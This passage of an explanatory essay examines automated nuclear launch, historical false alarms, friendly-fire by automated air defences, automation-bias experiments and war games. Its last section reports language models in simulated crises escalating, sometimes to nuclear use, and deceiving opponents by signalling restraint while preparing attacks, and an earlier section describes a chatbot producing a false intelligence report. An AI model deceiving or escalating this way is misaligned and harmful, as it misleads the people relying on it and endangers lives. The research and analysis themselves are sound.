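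This arrangement may not last. India has begun to store some missiles in sealed canisters, possibly with their warheads already attached, and now sends nuclear-armed submarines on patrol. Pakistan has built short-range missiles for use against an invading army, and its commanders might have to delegate launch authority early in a war to avoid losing the missiles. Both changes would reduce the time needed to launch, but Pakistan's would do so through predelegation, without automation.

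### What seven cases can show

No government is known to have let a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons against another country, although all seven states in these case studies have faced warning times of half an hour or less. Short warning therefore does not make automatic launch inevitable. The states with the least warning time have not automated the most. The Soviet Union, which automated more than any other state, drew up a fully automatic design but rejected it. What a state built depended on whether it could hide its weapons, how much it trusted its officers and what it could afford.

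The cases are much weaker evidence against the more modest claim that short warning makes automation more likely. Seven states are too few to separate the effect of warning time from the effects of wealth, geography and politics. Pakistan may have avoided automatic launch because it lacked the sensors, not because it preferred human judgement. If so, cheaper satellites and better software could lead it to adopt automatic launch. The cases are also not independent. Britain could be patient partly because it bought American missiles and was allied with the United States, and the Soviet Union and the United States watched each other's command systems closely.

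Secrecy makes the sample even less reliable. Perimeter entered service eight years before Blair described it in public, and French arrangements for a President's death remain unknown. A government that had built an automatic system might hide it for the reasons Thompson gave. None of these arrangements has been used after a nuclear attack, so nobody knows whether Soviet duty officers or British submarine commanders would have followed their instructions.

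## Incident reports: false alarms and automated weapons that misjudged

False alarms have tested nuclear warning systems many times. American officers dealt with an ambiguous signal through a series of telephone conferences. Duty officers at the main command centres first held a missile display conference. If the signal still looked threatening, they brought in senior officers for a threat assessment conference. The highest level, a missile attack conference, would have included the President. NORAD reported these totals:

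| | 1979 | 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display conferences | 1,544 | 3,815 |
| Missile display conferences on possible threats | 78 | 149 |
| Threat assessment conferences | 2 | 2 |

Few of these events were malfunctions. In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) told President Carter that duty officers quickly dismissed Soviet test launches, partly because the missiles generally headed in a harmless direction. A few signals lasted long enough for SAC to alert its bomber crews as a precaution.

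Sensors had detected something real in two of the four threat assessment conferences. On 3 October 1979 a radar on the Oregon coast mistook part of an old rocket falling out of orbit for a missile from a submarine. The call reached Brzezinski's aide William Odom at four in the morning. He found it "chilling" and wondered how to use the four or five minutes he thought were left, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). On 14 March 1980 the Soviet Union launched missiles from the Kuril Islands. Odom explained in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) that the area where one of them might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. That conference ended within five minutes. The other two, on 9 November 1979 and 3 June 1980, began with errors in NORAD's computers.

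### American alarms

The first well-known false alarm came on 5 October 1960, when a new radar at Thule in Greenland picked up the rising moon. A radar echo takes about 2.5 seconds to return from the moon, nearly 100 times as long as from a missile 4,000 kilometres away. But the radar sent many pulses a second, so the computer apparently matched each late echo to a more recent pulse and placed the moon within missile range.

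In popular accounts, the computer reported a Soviet attack with 99.9% certainty. Nathan Orlando, a political scientist at Benedictine College, repeats the figure in *Salvific User Error*, a 2026 article in the journal Survival that the Russian-language broadcaster RTVI quotes at length. At most, such a figure could measure how well the echoes matched the computer's criteria for a missile, not the chance of an attack. According to Orlando, the radar station explained the echoes before NORAD had told the President. NORAD's deputy commander, Roy Slemon, also had reason to doubt the warning because Nikita Khrushchev was in New York for a United Nations meeting. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) gives no percentage or exact time, and reports only that officers quickly understood the warning was false.

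The alarm of 9 November 1979 was harder to dismiss. Shortly before 9 a.m., screens at NORAD and two Pentagon command centres showed a massive Soviet attack, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, adds that SAC's screens showed it too, and that the attack looked designed to destroy American command centres, bombers and silos. All the screens took their data from NORAD's computers, so their agreement was not independent confirmation of an attack.

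Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, forwarded Harold Brown's explanation for the President. A test scenario had got into the live warning display. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed inconsistencies within a minute because some sensors sent them data directly. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine missiles on their way, but the infrared satellites and radars were working and had detected none. The threat assessment conference rejected the warning in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts NORAD's own assessment at eight minutes. By then ten fighters had taken off, along with the President's emergency command aircraft, which left without him.

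Most accounts blame a technician who loaded the wrong training tape. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion, because engineers were testing a new computer with simulation software, and the software's output reached the live display for reasons nobody could explain. NORAD's commander, General James Hartinger, wrote that tests had failed to reproduce the fault and that the cause might have been human error, computer error or both. NORAD had asked for a separate computer for such tests, but the request failed for lack of money. After the alarm, it built a separate test centre for $16 million, according to Gizmodo.

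Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, wrote that American bombers and missiles went on full alert that day. Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear force, although PBS notes that Minuteman crews received a preliminary warning.

The best-known story about the alarm of 9 November 1979 is probably about the alarm of 3 June 1980. Robert Gates, a former director of the CIA, wrote in his memoirs that Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom rang again to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. Gates blamed an exercise tape, and in 2012 the National Security Archive dated the calls to 9 November. But that alarm began in daytime and ended within minutes. Kimball dates the calls to 3 June, when an alarm came at night and lasted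 half an hour. Odom monitored the Pentagon's conference that night and called it "eerie", according to a later briefing by the National Security Archive. Gates seems to have combined the two alarms.

Brown described the June alarm minute by minute in the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). SAC's screens showed two missiles, then 200. In less than two minutes SAC ordered its bomber crews to start their engines, and after six minutes its screens showed 2,020 missiles. At 12 minutes the Pentagon's display showed 200 missiles, and soon afterward it showed 220 intercontinental missiles as having already landed. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. NORAD judged that there was no attack because no satellite or radar had detected one, and the conference ended 32 minutes after the first false reading.

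The officers had stopped believing in the attack long before that. Brown told Carter that they recognised the error within two or three minutes, because the boards that showed the missiles also showed that the sensors had detected none. Brown had an interest in reassuring Carter, but Brzezinski (1980) circulated a fact sheet that also reported strong signs of a false alarm in the direct sensor data.

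The fault was in a small computer that prepared NORAD's data for transmission. With no missiles to report, it should have sent a string of zeros, but it began replacing some zeros with 2s. NORAD's own screens stayed correct because they received their data by another route. The Pentagon blamed a 46-cent chip and a badly designed message. Its experts were not completely sure about the chip, which NORAD could not get to fail again, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside that statement in Brown's report.

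The error had appeared for six seconds on 28 May, and it returned on 6 June, after programmers had added code to catch it. SAC's crews started their engines again, but NORAD immediately said it had no confidence in the displays. According to the National Security Archive, NORAD had kept running its computers for three days to find the fault, so the search may have caused the second alarm. The command centres opened a permanent voice line so officers could tell each other to ignore a false display.

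Brown told Carter that the short flight time of missiles made a "semi-automated" warning system necessary, with people as a safeguard. This supports Gromyko's point that people depended on computers to combine the data, but the officers could still compare the result with what individual sensors had detected.

### Soviet and Russian alarms

On 26 September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the control centre for the Soviet Union's early warning satellites when the computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He thought the United States would not start a war with five missiles, and he knew that the satellite system was new and had not proved reliable, as Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) recounts. Operators watching the satellites' visible-light images had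 also seen no rocket. By his own later account, Petrov decided within about five minutes but could not be sure until ground radars had failed to detect any missiles. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for the heat of rocket engines.

Petrov reported the warning to headquarters as a malfunction, as the Irregular Warfare Center says. Orlando wrongly writes that he did nothing when procedure required him to report it. Chatham House says his superiors reprimanded him for breaking protocol, but Petrov said it was for failing to fill in the log.

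Orlando also believes that Petrov's superiors would almost certainly have ordered a launch if he had confirmed the attack. Podvig's account of the Soviet command system makes this doubtful, because the leaders would normally have waited for a nuclear explosion before launching. Even General Korobushin, who said they planned to launch before any explosion, expected radar to confirm an attack first. Petrov's judgement spared his superiors a frightening decision at a time of severe tension, but it was probably not the last safeguard. Most of the detail comes from interviews Petrov gave years later, so this case is less well documented than the American ones.

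A real rocket set off the alarm of 25 January 1995. Norwegian and American scientists had launched it from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. It was larger than earlier research rockets and climbed to about 1,450 kilometres. It looked to Russian radar operators like a missile from a submarine in the Norwegian Sea. A single missile could have been meant to blind the radars with a high-altitude nuclear explosion before a larger attack. Norway had told the Russian government about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crews.

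The warning went up the chain of command to President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within minutes, further tracking by the same radars ended the alarm by showing that the rocket would land well outside Russia. It came down near Spitsbergen. There is no good evidence that Yeltsin considered ordering a launch, though many accounts describe him as minutes from doing so. The radar had correctly detected a large rocket, and officials had caused the alarm by failing to pass on a letter.

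### Weapons that fired

Automated air defences have a worse record, because their crews may have only a minute or two to decide and can fire without approval from the capital. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system could fire automatically, but the captain, Will Rogers, made the decision to fire.

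The Navy's investigators, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had worked as designed. Its recordings showed that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian identification code. But crew members told Rogers that it was descending towards the ship and had sent a code used by Iranian F-14 fighters. The investigators thought an operator had probably picked up the military code from another aircraft on the runway, because his equipment was still aimed at the airport after the airliner had left.

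Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of a possible threat, while his ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. The investigators concluded that some of the crew had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected, which the investigators called "scenario fulfillment". Here, more trust in the computer's data would have saved the airliner. The investigators also recommended better displays, because the large screens in front of Rogers did not show altitude.

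On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado and killed its two crew. British investigators found that the battery's computer had classified the aircraft as a missile homing in on its radar. The criteria for identifying such missiles were very broad, and the Tornado's equipment for identifying itself as friendly had probably failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and had been trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The investigators thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

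On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. These were the only two friendly aircraft that Patriots shot down in 2003, although Chatham House says they downed "several" even with people in the loop. In a third incident, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery after its radar locked on to his aircraft.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriots operated largely automatically and that their crews had learned to trust the software. This might have suited a war with heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, however, Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile engaged. As in the base-rate calculation for nuclear alarms, even a small rate of misidentification could produce many false targets. The board recommended giving operators more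 control.

A similar error on 22 December 2024 involved less automation. The cruiser Gettysburg, which also carries Aegis, shot down an American F/A-18 during a Houthi attack. The ship had identified the returning jet as an anti-ship missile, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The data link that helps tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones had been down for about three hours that evening. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes the Navy's finding of an "expectation and false belief" that the link and the identification equipment were working. Observers on the ship also believed all friendly aircraft had landed.

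Early reports can misidentify the weapon responsible. After a later friendly-fire incident in Kuwait, most observers suspected a Kuwaiti Patriot, but The Wall Street Journal's sources blamed a Kuwaiti fighter jet, according to New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI*.

Air-defence cases are better evidence about antimissile systems such as Golden Dome than about a President deciding whether to retaliate, because retaliation can wait. The Patriot cases also show that requiring human approval may achieve little if the person has a minute to decide, no independent data and training that favours agreeing with the computer.

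### A false report about a Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN article, describes a more recent error. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the American military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Forces prepared to intercept the ship. According to the Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026), two of CNN's four anonymous sources said that armed troops were preparing to board, and two said that military aircraft were already in the air.

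Just before the operation, officials looked into the report and found that an analyst at a special operations command had written it with the help of a chatbot. The analyst had given the chatbot classified intercepts and public information, including details of the ship's manifest, and the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war".

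The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* has a misleading title, because no one received a warning of a nuclear attack and the planned response was to board a ship. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. AFP's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that US Central Command did not immediately comment. The account depends on one news organisation and four unnamed people, and the claim that the incident almost started a war is one source's opinion.

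No missile was in flight, and nothing about the ship required an answer within minutes. Some intelligence officials told CNN, however, that the spread of AI was itself pressuring analysts to work faster. The report's standard format also made it look more trustworthy than it was. The chatbot in 2026 had combined the sources into one conclusion, and readers could not tell how well each source supported it, whereas the officers in June 1980 could see the raw sensor readings beside the false display. Officials caught the error only when they checked how the analyst had produced the report.

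### What stopped the errors

Orlando sees the false alarms as evidence that people prevent nuclear war by departing from the rules. Drawing on Schelling and the strategist Bernard Brodie, he argues that deterrence depends on time, communication and the ability to reassess, and that doubt and fear lead people to make safer decisions than machines. Orlando would allow AI to analyse intelligence but not to decide on a launch. He also suggests that an enemy who suspects an automatic response may be more cautious, much like the argument for bluffing about a dead hand.

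Petrov fits this account better than the Americans who dismissed the alarms of 1979 and 1980. They mostly followed their procedures by checking whether the satellites and radars supported the display. Engineers had made this check possible years earlier by sending sensor data directly to several command centres. Brown concluded that the system had worked because it let people overrule a computer. Huessy, in *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, goes further and uses a Senate committee's findings to argue that these alarms did not bring the United States close to war.

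A simple program could have made the same comparison on 3 June. An automatic launch system connected only to SAC's display might have fired in response to the 2,020 missiles shown there, but one that also required satellite and radar detections would not have. So the American cases are stronger evidence for the value of independent sensors than for the value of human intuition.

People also caused or prolonged several of the errors. They tested software on a live warning computer, failed to pass on Norway's notice and misread correct data aboard the Vincennes. However, a rule covers only the failures its designers foresaw, as Borning pointed out about the moon. A person could take into account that Khrushchev was in New York, even though no rule mentioned it. The evidence therefore supports keeping people in the decision, especially for unfamiliar errors, but they need time and separate sources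 of information to be of much use.

According to the National Security Archive's summary, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that a false alarm could have been much more dangerous during a Soviet missile test or severe tension with Moscow. Sensors would then have detected real missiles, and officers would have been readier to believe the display. Sagan also thought that blaming a cheap chip or a wrong tape let officials avoid dealing with deeper faults in the organisation. When journalists asked whether Soviet officers might respond to an American alert with one of their own, a Pentagon official could only hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good.

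Secrecy hides an unknown number of other cases. The alarm of 28 May 1980 stayed out of public view for about three decades, and Brown told Carter that the repairs should proceed "with a minimum of publicity". Hindsight distorts the known cases, because an officer who doubted a false alarm looks wise afterwards, though the same doubt during a real attack would look like a disastrous mistake. Stories of narrow escapes also tend to gain details such as the 99.9% certainty.

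The most serious limit is that historians can study only alarms that did not end in nuclear war. People rejected the warning in all five famous nuclear cases, but that would happen about 5% of the time even if they had only a 55% chance of rejecting each one. And if a single mistake would have caused a war that no historians survived, any historian looking back would find a perfect record, whatever the true chance was.

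Less serious failures, however, leave records. Of the 227 possible threats that NORAD discussed in 1979 and 1980, only four led to a threat assessment conference and none to a conference with the President. This is good evidence that the American checks worked when the United States and the Soviet Union were not in a direct military confrontation, but no comparable record exists for a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

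## Experiments and war games with people and with language models

Few records show how officers or leaders handled a nuclear alarm during a crisis, so researchers have put people into invented crises. An experimenter can change one fact at a time and see what difference it makes, which a historian can't do. But the players know nobody will die if they get it wrong. More recently, researchers have had language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play the leaders.

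### Teams that feared losing control of their weapons

In 2018 Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs war gaming at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, devised a game about a cyberattack on nuclear command. Andersen reported her account of it in the Atlantic article *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*. The players, acting as a president's cabinet, learn that an enemy is considering a nuclear strike and may be able to cut the link between the president and the missile crews. Schneider said that in many games, players wanted to automate the launch completely and let algorithms decide when to retaliate. This unsettled her more than when players passed the decision to officers at the missile sites.

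*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) analysed the choices of 115 teams, with 580 players in total, in a war game. They played online or at universities, military colleges and research laboratories in several countries. Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a fictional country. In the first scenario, an equally strong neighbour has taken over one of the country's border regions. In the second, the neighbour has invaded and is considering a nuclear strike.

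The researchers randomly gave each team one of four starting positions. Some teams had a cyber weapon that would probably stop the neighbour from launching its nuclear weapons. Others learned that the neighbour had such a weapon against them, and the rest were in both situations or neither.

| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Launched a nuclear attack, second scenario |
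|---|---|---|
| A cyber weapon | 41% | 21% |
| A cyber weapon and a vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| A vulnerability | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

Only teams with the cyber weapon used nuclear weapons. This fits Ellsberg's arithmetic, in which a good chance of paralysing the enemy's command makes a first strike more attractive. By the same arithmetic, a country with a vulnerable command should also be quicker to strike, because it has more to lose by waiting, but the vulnerable teams did the opposite. Among players whose team had only the vulnerability, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second said it made them more restrained with nuclear weapons. The samples are small, with about 29 teams in each position, so 21% is only about six teams.

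Some vulnerable teams took the decision to retaliate away from the country's leaders. One planned to "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces", and another to disable its command network "to bring to an autonomous level". A third authorised lower-level commanders to retaliate after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, and planned to tell the neighbour about this. A fourth planned to announce that every nuclear site could retaliate on its own if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war.

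The third plan is predelegation, and the fourth may be too. The first two are so brief that it is hard to tell whether a machine or an officer would fire. Schneider and colleagues wrote that "many teams" chose predelegation or automation, but they gave no separate count for automation, and none of the plans they quoted mentions artificial intelligence. Andersen goes further, writing that "AI alone would decide", although he concedes that players rarely spelled out their instructions. Schneider may also have been recalling discussions that were not recorded in the written plans.

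Just over half of the players had at least 15 years of professional experience, 18% were students or at the start of their careers, and 16% said they had expertise in nuclear weapons. The full group was more mixed than Andersen's description of the players as former heads of state, foreign ministers and senior NATO officers.

The teams chose to automate because they feared that their orders would not get through, which was also the fear behind Perimeter and Eisenhower's instructions to his commanders. Short warning played little part, since the teams had about three hours for the two scenarios and no missile was in flight. The game therefore supports the idea that leaders are tempted to hand over the decision when their command is vulnerable, but it didn't test whether a shorter flight time would have the same effect.

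The game also made handing control to a machine look easier than it would be. The researchers told vulnerable teams that the cyberattack would very probably work and that nobody knew how to fix the weakness. They chose this extreme case deliberately, and acknowledged that such an attack would be unlikely to work unless a country's command system was highly centralised with few backups. No opponent responded to the plans, so a team that wrote "dead hand" never faced a false alarm with the machine switched on. The team also didn't have to work out how to build the machine during a crisis. Soviet leaders, whose engineers had an actual design for such a machine, rejected it.

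A further danger is that using the cyber weapon may lead the other country to remove its leaders from the decision, as some vulnerable teams did. In the second scenario, 82% of teams with only the weapon used it, as did 92% of those that were also vulnerable. Over 30% of teams without the weapon wrote it into their plans anyway. No game put two teams against each other, so the games did not test whether one team's use of the weapon would lead another to remove its leaders.

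In early 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research group in Washington, ran a separate series of crisis games for players with at least ten years of national security experience. The organisers varied what the players knew about a rival's use of AI. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that this had no observable effect on their strategy. The result is some evidence against the idea that fear of a faster rival pushes each side to automate. But the players were handling a single crisis, while a government decides over many years how to build its command system. With so few games, only a large effect would have shown up.

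### Whether people defer to a machine

A leader who accepts whatever the computer recommends has little control over a decision, even when the final say is theirs. Political scientist Michael Horowitz and military technology researcher Lauren Kahn tested how readily people do this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country or an adversary.

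After five practice rounds, the participants tried to identify ten aircraft with some features hidden, and had either 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice labeled as coming from a human analyst or an AI algorithm. Some advisers were labeled as extensively tested and others as still in testing, but the advice was right or wrong at random. Participants could then change their answer, and did so in 23% of the rounds with advice.

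How often people changed their answers to follow AI advice depended on how much they knew about AI. Horowitz and Kahn estimated the rate at 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more and 16% for those with the most. They concluded that a little knowledge leads people to trust a system without noticing its limits. The differences are modest, and all three groups usually kept their own answers.

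Changing an answer is not necessarily a sign of bias. In the practice rounds, participants got an average of 2.65 out of five aircraft right, when guessing would have given 2.5. Most scored close to chance even with no time limit and nothing hidden. Many had no better evidence than the machine's answer, and a person in that position may be wise to listen to an extensively tested adviser.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, came closer to measuring bias. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked only at the easier rounds, in which participants could check their answers against a guide.

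The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of these rounds and the civilians in 9.0%. Both percentages include rounds in which the AI was right, which lowers them. For rounds with wrong advice alone, Kahn and colleagues estimated that the cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the civilians about 18%, after adjusting for skill, age, sex and knowledge of AI. The cadets behaved roughly as one would want officers to, changing their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing and hardly distinguishing between AI and human advisers.

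Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education might explain the difference, but acknowledge their experiment can't prove it. They surveyed the civilians in 2022, before chatbots became widespread, and the cadets three years later. The cadets also did better in practice, answering 77% of questions correctly compared with 52% for the civilians. Fewer than half of those invited took part, and those who did may have been more interested in the subject.

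Kahn and colleagues also reported that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and described this as aversion to algorithms. The figure probably exaggerates the groups' distrust, because it seems to count as rejections the rounds in which a cadet kept a first answer that the AI had confirmed. The 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, and about 44% of all rounds had AI advice, so about 519 of the easier rounds would have had it. The analysis covered 516 rounds, which is nearly all of them.

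Neither experiment isolates time pressure. In the harder rounds of the nine-country study, people switched about 3.5 percentage points more often on AI advice and 4 points more often on human advice. This suggests that people under strain rely more on any adviser, not just machines. But the harder rounds also hid more of the aircraft and always came last, so the shorter time limit may not have caused the increase. Horowitz and Kahn proposed no new hypothesis about time limits because they thought earlier research had already established that time limits make people rely more on automation. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* says that learning how AI influences people making hard decisions should be a top priority. A direct test would show people the same picture and advice but randomly vary the time limit.

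The aircraft task also differs from a warning centre in ways that could make people look more independent than they are. Participants gave their own answer before they heard the advice, whereas a duty officer may see the computer's conclusion first. The experiment lasted only a few minutes. A 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more of these errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one of varying accuracy. A warning system that has correctly identified thousands of test launches could lead its operators to stop checking it, as some Patriot crews did with their software.

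The cadets did well because they could compare the AI's answer with a picture. The officers who rejected the American alarms of 1979 and 1980 had a similar advantage, because they could look at data from individual sensors. A President receives a summary from officers who got theirs from a computer, and has nothing to compare it with. We would learn more about York's "pre-programmed President" from an experiment on that situation, but neither study included one.

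### Whether an automated threat works better

A government might also automate a launch to make a threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea on the British public and members of parliament (MPs) in *Delegating Destruction* (International Organization, 2026). They described the method and results at length in a preprint, *Out of the Loop* (2025). In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to defend.

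Every participant first read a scenario in which Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia but doesn't mention nuclear weapons. They then read a scenario with an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon against targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO ignored the warning. In the automated version of this threat, Russia's AI systems would launch the weapon as soon as Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or aircraft, while in the other version the decision stayed with Putin.

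In September 2023, 800 members of the public each read one of the two nuclear threats. Those who read the automated threat put the chance that Russia would carry out its threat 12.3 percentage points higher than the other group did, and the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake 13 points higher. They were also more likely to strongly oppose crossing Putin's line (20%, compared with 10.9%).

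The wording probably contributed to these differences, because the automated version included an explicit statement that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that statement for a second survey of about 1,060 people in February 2024. The automated threat was still more believable, but it no longer had a statistically significant effect on whether people would cross the line.

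The 117 MPs took part in October 2024, with the milder wording. Each read both nuclear threats, in random order.

| MPs' average answers | Warning without nuclear threat | Nuclear threat, not automated | Nuclear threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
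| Chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake | – | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Automation made almost no difference to whether the MPs believed the threat. It made them slightly more reluctant to cross the line, by 0.18 points on the seven-point scale. When the MPs were simply divided into those who supported crossing the line and those who did not, support was about 9 percentage points lower for the automated threat, or ten or eleven MPs. Schwartz and Horowitz used tests that look for a difference in only one direction. In a two-sided test, the chance of a difference as large as 0.18 points if automation had no real effect would be about 8%, above the usual cut-off of 5%.

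Schwartz and Horowitz offered two explanations for why the threat worked better when a computer was involved, even though it was no more believable. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimate, and so more anxious to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought backing down would be easier to explain to voters. Neither explanation has been tested. MPs who read both versions may also simply have noticed what had changed and responded to it.

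In a magazine article, Schwartz and Horowitz wrote that automated threats were "more credible" and made respondents more willing to back down. The claim about credibility is true of the public but not of the MPs, who are closer to the decisions in question. In their preprint, they write more cautiously that the result for MPs suggests the incentive to automate is somewhat limited.

Making the threat nuclear mattered more than automating it. In the first public survey, support for crossing the line fell from 54% after the vague warning to 45% after an explicit nuclear threat of either kind. Explicit threats also had drawbacks for Russia, because they increased British public support for military spending and for keeping nuclear weapons.

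Participants also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. This removed the main obstacle to an automated threat, the suspicion that it is a bluff. The experiment therefore gives an upper estimate of what automation might gain, and even this estimate was small for MPs.

### Language models in simulated crises

A government that had decided to rely on a language model would also need to know how it behaves in a crisis. The first well-known studies used models that companies have since replaced. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, control eight fictional nations in repeated simulations. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that arms races developed even from a neutral start, and that all five models escalated in some form when peaceful choices were available. According to *Managing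 Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), some of the escalation was sudden and even nuclear, and it followed no predictable pattern.

The same year, Lamparth and colleagues, including Schneider, compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Payne (2026) reports in *AI Arms and Influence* that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and that the framing of the scenario strongly affected their choices. Lamparth's study is still useful because it had a human comparison group, which most simulations with language models lack.

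Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, objected that most of this work used single decisions or simple scoring, with no room for reputation or learning. His own simulation pitted GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another as the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

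On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender through diplomacy and conventional war to an all-out nuclear launch. To represent accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that model that the escalation was unintended.

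No model ever gave in or withdrew; at most, they reduced the level of violence. They rarely launched all-out nuclear attacks, but Payne found no sign that a taboo on nuclear weapons held them back. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. The models also tried to deceive each other by signalling restraint while preparing to attack.

Nine games had no time limit, and twelve had a deadline. The most relevant result is that Claude won all its open-ended games against the other models but only a third of those with a deadline, while GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games and 75% of those with a deadline. One of the models seemed passive when it had unlimited time but was willing to launch a strategic nuclear attack when it faced defeat at a deadline. The win rates suggest that this was GPT-5.2.

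These percentages come from very few games. Judging by Payne's totals, GPT-5.2 played other models in only four open-ended games and eight with a deadline. The games with a deadline also used a different crisis, which may explain part of the change. The deadline limited the number of turns, not the time a model had to think. This put the model in the position of a leader who will lose unless he acts soon, not of an officer with three minutes to interpret a signal.

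Even so, the reversal is a warning about testing. Someone who had watched GPT-5.2 only in the open-ended games might have judged it safe, perhaps even too timid. A nuclear crisis is likely to include deadlines, so testers who leave them out could miss the most important behaviour.

In August 2026, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* extended this kind of testing beyond escalation to arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The broader set of questions may show whether a model that is aggressive in a war game is also aggressive elsewhere. There is already some sign of such consistency from an earlier tournament of the prisoner's dilemma, where each player can cooperate with or betray the other. Payne and a colleague found that Google's model was ruthless and that OpenAI's stayed cooperative even when this badly hurt its score.

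#### What prompts and scores do to the result

A language model responds to the situation its instructions describe. Payne gave one of his two countries a risk-tolerant leader, so some of the boldness in the games may have come from the model's assigned role. Lamparth's experts would also have reacted to a change in the scenario, but Payne's summary suggests that the models were especially sensitive to such changes, so a result from one set of instructions may not hold under another.

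All 21 of Payne's games produced a winner. Of these, 86% ended in a knockout, and the rest went to the side ahead at the end. A settlement that left both countries intact but dissatisfied would therefore have counted as a loss for one of them. Wiener saw this danger in a machine that wins on points. A player that never gives in may be playing Payne's game well, and different scoring might produce a more accommodating player.

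Neither human players nor models have anything at stake in such a simulation, but people bring their fears and habits with them. Schneider and colleagues cite Schelling's observation that players could become so absorbed that they treated a game as real. Even in the second scenario of their game, only 9% of teams used nuclear weapons, and players often said that they wanted to avoid nuclear war. One player reported being "overruled and impeached" by the rest of the team for pushing to use the arsenal. Payne's models each played alone, without teammates who could overrule them.

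That 9% is not a fair benchmark for the models because Schneider's teams wrote a single plan for each scenario and never saw the enemy's reply, while Payne's models played many turns against an opponent that kept escalating. People might also have escalated further in a game like that. Payne says simulations are useful only if researchers check them against how people are known to reason.

It is also unclear what could serve as a check. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* notes that there is no data from nuclear wars to train a model on. Models have learned from histories of crises, strategic theory and fiction, so their escalation may partly repeat what people have written about nuclear war. The article adds that an enemy could try to manipulate a model by feeding it misleading data, and that protecting models against this has proved very difficult. None of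 the simulations described here tested that weakness, which a real enemy would have good reason to exploit.

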